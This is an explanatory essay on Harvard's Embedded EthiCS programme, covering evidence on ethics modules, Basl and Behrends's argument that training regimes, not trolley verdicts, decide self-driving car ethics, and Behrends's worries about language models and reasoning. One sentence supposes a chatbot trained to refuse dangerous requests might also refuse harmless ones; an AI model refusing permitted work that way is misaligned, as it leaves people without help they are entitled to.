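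Harvard's published evidence comes mainly from short surveys that students completed after the pilot classes. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the 2019 paper of the same title, gives results for nine courses. At least 80% of respondents in every course agreed that the class was interesting. The share who agreed that it helped them think more clearly about the moral issues ranged from 60% in the introductory AI course to 100% in the data systems course.

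The second question is closer to the programme's aim, but the answers still depend on students' judgments of their own thinking. The survey had no comparison group either. Grosz, Behrends and their co-authors wanted to measure effects over several years and compare their approach with others. They thought surveys before and after a single course would be of little use, because each module is a small part of the course.

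*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study of a similar programme at Northeastern, reports that ethics modules had become popular faster than evidence of their benefits had appeared. The study found positive results, but they may not carry over to Harvard, since Northeastern builds all its modules around a single framework for analysing values in design, while Harvard's vary in approach.

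The University of Toronto has studied its own programme for longer. Its *Publications and Presentations* summarises three studies by Diane Horton and colleagues. In the first, from 2022, students took two modules in an early programming course. Afterwards they were more interested in ethics and technology, and more confident about identifying and discussing ethical issues.

The second study, from 2023, addresses the argument from repetition. Horton and colleagues studied students who had modules in several courses and concluded that more modules are not necessarily better. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), the benefit of a first module was reproducible, but taking several in one semester did not make students feel more capable. Their scores fell between semesters, and later modules brought them back to the original level.

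That result suggests that later modules maintain students' confidence more than they increase it. It supports spacing modules across a degree, but gives little support to Harvard's expectation that their effects will compound. But the study measured confidence, and students' skill could have kept improving after their confidence levelled off. In November 2026, *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* still listed as an open question whether students who meet ethics in theoretical courses use it in later technical ones.

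*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports a survey covering many kinds of computing ethics teaching, from full courses to brief modules. Students who had received such teaching felt more able to make a difference, but were also more inclined to think that social problems have technical solutions. The survey can't show that the teaching caused either attitude. Still, an assignment to design a fairer algorithm could encourage the belief in technical solutions, unless the teacher makes clear, as Vredenburgh did, that a better algorithm may not be enough.

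### Students' doubts

Some Harvard students have been less impressed than the pilot surveys would suggest. In *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, an article in the Harvard Crimson's magazine, Lattman (2023) describes a module in CS 51, a programming course Lattman was taking. About 50 of nearly 200 students came. The professor had called the class "a kind of post-exam treat", which is not how the 2019 paper advises professors to present a module.

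The low attendance also affects how to interpret the surveys. In the pilot, 95% of respondents from CS 51 found their module interesting. If only a quarter of the class had come then too, that figure would be weak evidence of what the absent students thought.

Some students criticised the modules. Naomi Bashkansky said that students often know the correct answer in advance, such as not harming a particular group. Alexander Pedersen thought his first module was very good and the later ones "almost funny-bad". He felt that many of the philosophers didn't understand the technical material well enough, and he called the programme "almost just performative". But Amy Zhou said the classes had made her think about the world in different ways, and Annabel Lowe liked having a real-world application in a department that usually teaches theory.

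These are a handful of students, and Lattman did not choose them as a sample. Pedersen's complaint is about how well some philosophers carried out the method. Salil Vadhan, a computer science professor, described a better match in his course, where students had a homework problem on modelling ideas of fairness mathematically. Bashkansky's complaint doesn't fit Vredenburgh's module well, because its students must choose between definitions of fairness that each seem reasonable.

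Lattman's own objection is harder to answer. The CS 51 assignment asked what a software engineer should do if they foresaw that a design would cause harm. Lattman wrote that she would not make that design choice, and thought any decent person would say the same. But she had not learned how to foresee the harm, or what to do if a manager told her to go ahead. She points out that Mark Zuckerberg, as a Harvard student, knew that his website for ranking classmates by their looks was dubious and built it anyway. In the terms of Behrends's theoretical work, he saw a normative reason against building it but didn't act on it. A philosopher can teach students to recognise and weigh such reasons, but can't guarantee that they will act on them.

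Simmons told Lattman that student feedback had been extremely positive and that she expected repeated modules to have an effect. She said the real test would be the work that Harvard's students do in industry, which will take time to measure. In a 2023 column in The Harvard Crimson, Kopec, the programme's director, said that modules let a small team cover a lot of material, but that new professorships in computer science and philosophy, with joint courses on computing ethics, would solve many problems.

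The third Toronto study, from 2024, comes closest to the test Simmons has in mind. Horton and colleagues asked whether students who had taken modules were better at recognising ethical issues during work placements, and whether the modules had helped them deal with those issues. The results suggest that the modules can help, although the researchers rely at least partly on students' own reports and call for further assessment. Placements are also short, and students rarely have the authority to stop a project during one.

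## What has Behrends argued about self-driving cars and language models?

Embedded EthiCS expects philosophers to learn how a technology works before they teach its ethics. Behrends and John Basl think many people who write about self-driving cars have skipped that step. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Basl and Behrends argue that both sides of a long dispute about how such cars should crash have misunderstood the choice designers face.

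### Trolley cases and car crashes

A trolley case is a thought experiment in which someone must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that fewer people, or different people, die. In the classic version, the trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this would be wrong, even though the numbers are the same. Philosophers compare such cases to find out what makes the moral difference. One suggestion is that the man's death would be the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect.

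Self-driving cars seem to make trolley cases real. Suppose several pedestrians run into the road, and a car can avoid them only by turning onto the pavement and killing someone there. A human driver would have almost no control over the outcome, but engineers might be able to decide in advance what the car will do. Basl and Behrends use the term "trolley optimists" for people who would work out the right choice in a trolley case, then program the car to make the same choice in the matching crash.

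Some optimists would let the public decide. The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed visitors pairs of possible crashes and asked which one the car should choose. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that millions of people have answered such questions, and that the answers differed between countries on matters such as whether to save the young before the old. The same researchers found that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own cars to protect the passengers. In 2016, a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first, but he retracted the statement after an outcry.

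Trolley pessimists think we should not use trolley cases to program cars. Some distrust imaginary examples in general. Others, including Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, point out that the bystander knows exactly what each choice will do and faces no legal consequences, whereas carmakers must deal with uncertainty and liability. Basl and Behrends reply that a thought experiment can include both. For example, the switch could have an 80% chance of working, or the bystander could be liable for damages. They think a better reason for pessimism comes from the way engineers build the cars.

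### What engineers choose when they train a car

A programmer writes out every step of a traditional program, but in machine learning, engineers supply a training set, a collection of examples with information about which responses are desirable. A learning algorithm uses the examples to produce a program, which the engineers hope will also respond well to situations outside the set. Basl and Behrends compare this to training a dog. Nobody can wire a dog's brain to respond to "sit", so the trainer gets the dog to sit, rewards it and repeats this until it sits on command.

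If a car learns to drive in this way, engineers can't just program in what it should do in one kind of crash. To make it swerve away from a crowd, they could add such crashes to the training set and label swerving as the desired response. But those examples could also affect how the car drives the rest of the time.

Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about whether to include crashes in a self-driving car's training. One wants to leave them out because they are very rare and the car should train for the situations it is likely to meet. The other says that even rare crashes matter enormously, so the car must do the right thing in them. The first replies that too much crash training could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into more crashes. Deciding what the car should do in one crash doesn't settle this ethical disagreement, which is about how to train the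 car for everything it will do.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose regime 1 covers only ordinary driving, while regime 2 includes many crashes in which the car learns to hit one person instead of five. Over the same distance, the two regimes have these results:

| | Unavoidable crashes | Deaths in each | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Regime 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

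A designer who wants to save the most lives will pick regime 1, although its cars do worse in each crash. She is following the principle that more lives matter more, but applying it to all of the car's driving. Someone who saw one of those cars hit five people instead of one might miss this and think she had ignored the lesson of the classic trolley case.

The answer depends on the figures. If regime 2 led to only 40 crashes, it would cause 40 deaths and she should choose it. Basl and Behrends offer no evidence that crash training makes cars less safe overall, and they don't recommend either approach. They only need to show that it could, because the optimist applies the trolley verdict directly to the car without checking whether it does.

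Even if crashes are left out, the car will still do something when one happens. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that crashes are rare in the data, so a learned system may have too few examples to respond well. Under regime 1, a car might therefore hit the larger group even though no one decided that it should.

Heather Roff had already objected to trolley cases on technical grounds in Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, arguing that anyone who understands how self-driving cars learn will see that other design choices matter far more. In *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles*, Behrends and Basl (2022) argue that the trolley debate rested on a mistaken assumption about how engineers would build the cars, and that correcting it shows how to argue about the ethics of any technology that uses machine learning. The same issue could arise with a chatbot if training it to refuse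 dangerous requests also made it refuse harmless ones.

### What trolley cases are still good for

Basl and Behrends still think trolley cases are useful for testing general principles. For example, the classic case seems to support the principle that we should always save the most lives, while the case of the man on the bridge seems to count against it. Designers can then apply whatever principle passes these tests when they choose a training regime.

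This is close to Geoff Keeling's position in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). Keeling's article came out before Basl and Behrends's paper, but he considers a similar objection, that trolley verdicts take the form of explicit rules, which learned systems don't follow. He accepts that this defeats any attempt to use trolley cases as inputs to a crash algorithm, but he thinks their real use is to identify what matters morally. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps explain how real gases behave even though no gas is ideal.

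For example, some engineers and psychologists might say that a car's main aim should be to avoid harm. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake, letting the motorcyclist hit and kill the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving everyone else. If harm is all that matters, the car must accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, which suggests a moral difference between killing people and letting them die.

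Keeling also responds to the problem of uncertainty. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. To do this, we need to know how good or bad each outcome is, and he thinks trolley cases help us work that out.

So Keeling largely agrees with Basl and Behrends about what trolley cases can do. But some principles are harder to apply to a training regime than others. If the aim is to save lives, a designer can add up the deaths, as in the table. But if it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving others, and regime 1 will occasionally produce a car that accelerates into a motorcyclist, though nobody trained it to, it is unclear whether the designer has broken the rule or only taken a risk that a car will do something the rule forbids. The usual trolley cases don't help, because they involve one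 person making one choice. Philosophers would need new cases about choosing between regimes. The case of the two programmers is a start, but Basl and Behrends use it only to apply the principle of saving the most lives.

In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (2022), Peter Königs doubts that trolley cases are a good test of principles. Most people say it is wrong to push the man off the bridge, but in one study a majority thought it permissible to drop him onto the track by opening a trapdoor with a switch. It is hard to see why the method should make a moral difference. Königs concludes that our intuitions about such cases probably respond to things that don't matter. He would rely instead on more general judgments, such as that people in cars should not shift the risks of driving onto cyclists and pedestrians.

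If Königs is right, trolley cases lose most of the role that Basl and Behrends leave for them. Their main argument would still hold, since it doesn't depend on any verdict about a trolley case. In his work on reasons, Behrends also relies on intuitions about imaginary people, such as Parfit's agent who wants to be in agony. Königs gives no direct reason to distrust these intuitions, because he limits his doubts to dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others and closely related cases.

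Nyholm, who does not cite Basl and Behrends, thinks the comparison with trolleys is useful even where it fails, because explaining the differences clarifies what matters in real crashes. He recommends using it as one method among several. Basl and Behrends use the comparison in much this way, since they arrive at the importance of training by asking why the trolley verdict doesn't carry over to self-driving cars.

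### What if engineers can set crash behaviour separately?

Basl and Behrends assume that designers can't choose how a car behaves in one situation without affecting how it behaves in others. If designers could, the optimists' method would look much better. In the invented example, a designer could train the car under regime 1 and add a separate module that takes over only when a crash is unavoidable. There would still be 10 crashes, but each would kill one person, so 10 people would die instead of 50.

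In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a module of this kind. When braking can't prevent a collision, it overrides the rest of the system and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They trained and tested it on 200 written scenarios, not in a car on the road. One version was supposed to minimise casualties, but it learned partly from two raters' judgments about which actions were more ethical. It chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, because the raters often preferred that the car sacrifice itself. It did much better when the researchers removed the raters' feedback.

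A module like this would make it possible to program a verdict, but someone would still have to decide whose verdict to use. Two raters are far too few to represent the public. If Königs is right, a larger survey would only collect a greater number of unreliable intuitions.

The tests also can't show how often the module would take over by mistake, because in every scenario the collision was already unavoidable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the module misclassified 200 ordinary situations as unavoidable crashes, and that one in four of the resulting swerves killed someone. That would add 50 deaths to the 10 from real crashes, making the car worse than it was without the module. The optimists' method would work only if such mistakes were rare enough. Engineers could raise the module's threshold for taking over, but it would then miss some real crashes. Setting that threshold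 would again be a choice that affects the car's driving as a whole, which is the kind of choice Basl and Behrends say engineers have to make.

Even an accurate module might rarely be needed. Keeling discusses Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit is unlikely to face such a dilemma, while a car moving too fast to stop probably won't have enough control to choose.

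Companies disagree about how much of a car's driving to leave to one learned system. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the car that checks the routes its learned driver proposes. Waymo (2026) calls this choice non-negotiable and criticises "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model turns camera images directly into steering commands. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end system, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that "codifying human values was really difficult".

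Basl and Behrends's argument applies most clearly to cars like Tesla's, which have no separate place to put a rule about crashes. Waymo's cars show that a learned driver can work alongside an independent layer that checks whether a route is safe. But that check is a different task from choosing between victims when no route is safe.

### Do language models make people reason worse?

Behrends has said much less about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI dulling our minds?* (2025), he said he was "very worried" about what general-use models would do to people's critical reasoning. He pointed out that tools already affect how people do mental work. For example, people remember more when they take notes by hand than when they type, and predictive text changes the words they choose. He would therefore be "stunned" if people who often used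 language models for many purposes did not start to approach reasoning differently.

This is a good argument that people's thinking will change, but it is less clear that their thinking will get worse. Remembering less is a loss, but an email with different words may be just as good. Karen Thornber, a literature professor interviewed for the same article, gave an example closer to what worries Behrends when she said that people who use satellite navigation know their city's streets less well. Many drivers can live with that, but losing the ability to reason would be more serious, because people need it to tell when a chatbot is wrong.

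Behrends cited an MIT Media Lab study as initial evidence. According to Briefly's *What will AI mean for humanity?*, researchers compared 54 students who wrote with ChatGPT, with internet search or without help, and recorded their brain activity using sensors on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The ChatGPT group showed much less activity.

That is about 18 students per group if the groups were equal, and the Gazette noted that the study was small and had not been peer reviewed. More basically, brain activity is not a direct measure of how well someone reasons. Someone using a calculator probably thinks less about arithmetic at the time, but may be no worse at it afterwards. A study of essay writing also can't show what happens to people who use a model every day for many different tasks, which is what Behrends was talking about.

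Other evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. One Useful Thing's *Against "Brain Damage"* describes a randomised World Bank study of a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, where students used an AI tutor with guidance from teachers. The students made large gains, but the comparison group had no extra programme, so it's hard to know how much of the gain came from the AI. In a large Harvard physics class, students learned more from a carefully prompted AI tutor than from active-learning classes.

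These results are compatible with what Behrends said, because the students learned particular subjects with tools that teachers or researchers had set up for the purpose. The studies didn't test whether using chatbots for everything affects reasoning in general. Dan Levy, who teaches public policy at Harvard, made a similar distinction in the Gazette article, saying that students learn little if AI does the work for them but may learn more if it does the work with them.

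Behrends was also less worried about experts using AI for specific tasks. He gave the example of a doctor who uses it to make sure she hasn't overlooked an unusual disease. She can already make a diagnosis herself. A medical student who always asked the AI first might never learn to do that, even though the subject is just as narrow. So whether people think before asking for help may matter, as well as the kind of tool they use.

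### Can language models reason about anything?

Behrends's other concern was that language models were overhyped as general reasoners that could take over some of our thinking on any topic. He said the companies making them have an interest in presenting their possibilities as limitless. That interest is a good reason to check what the companies say, but it doesn't show that their claims are wrong.

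Models have improved a lot since he said this, so a claim that was hype in 2025 may be true of a later model. But a model can be good at some kinds of reasoning without being good at all of them. Thornber told the Harvard Gazette that AI could help with analysis, inference and some kinds of problem-solving, but that it was less reliable at evaluation and people could not yet hand over reflection to it.

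Models are also easier to test on some topics than on others. An expert can check a chatbot's calculation, but there is no agreed solution to compare with its advice on whether someone should move her father into a care home. Success at calculations can't show how good or bad that advice would be.

The worry about the people who use models also remains as the models improve. The more often a model is right, the more sensible it is to rely on it, and the less practice people get at working things out for themselves. An engineer who let a model do all her calculations might save a lot of time, but she would still need to be able to spot an error.
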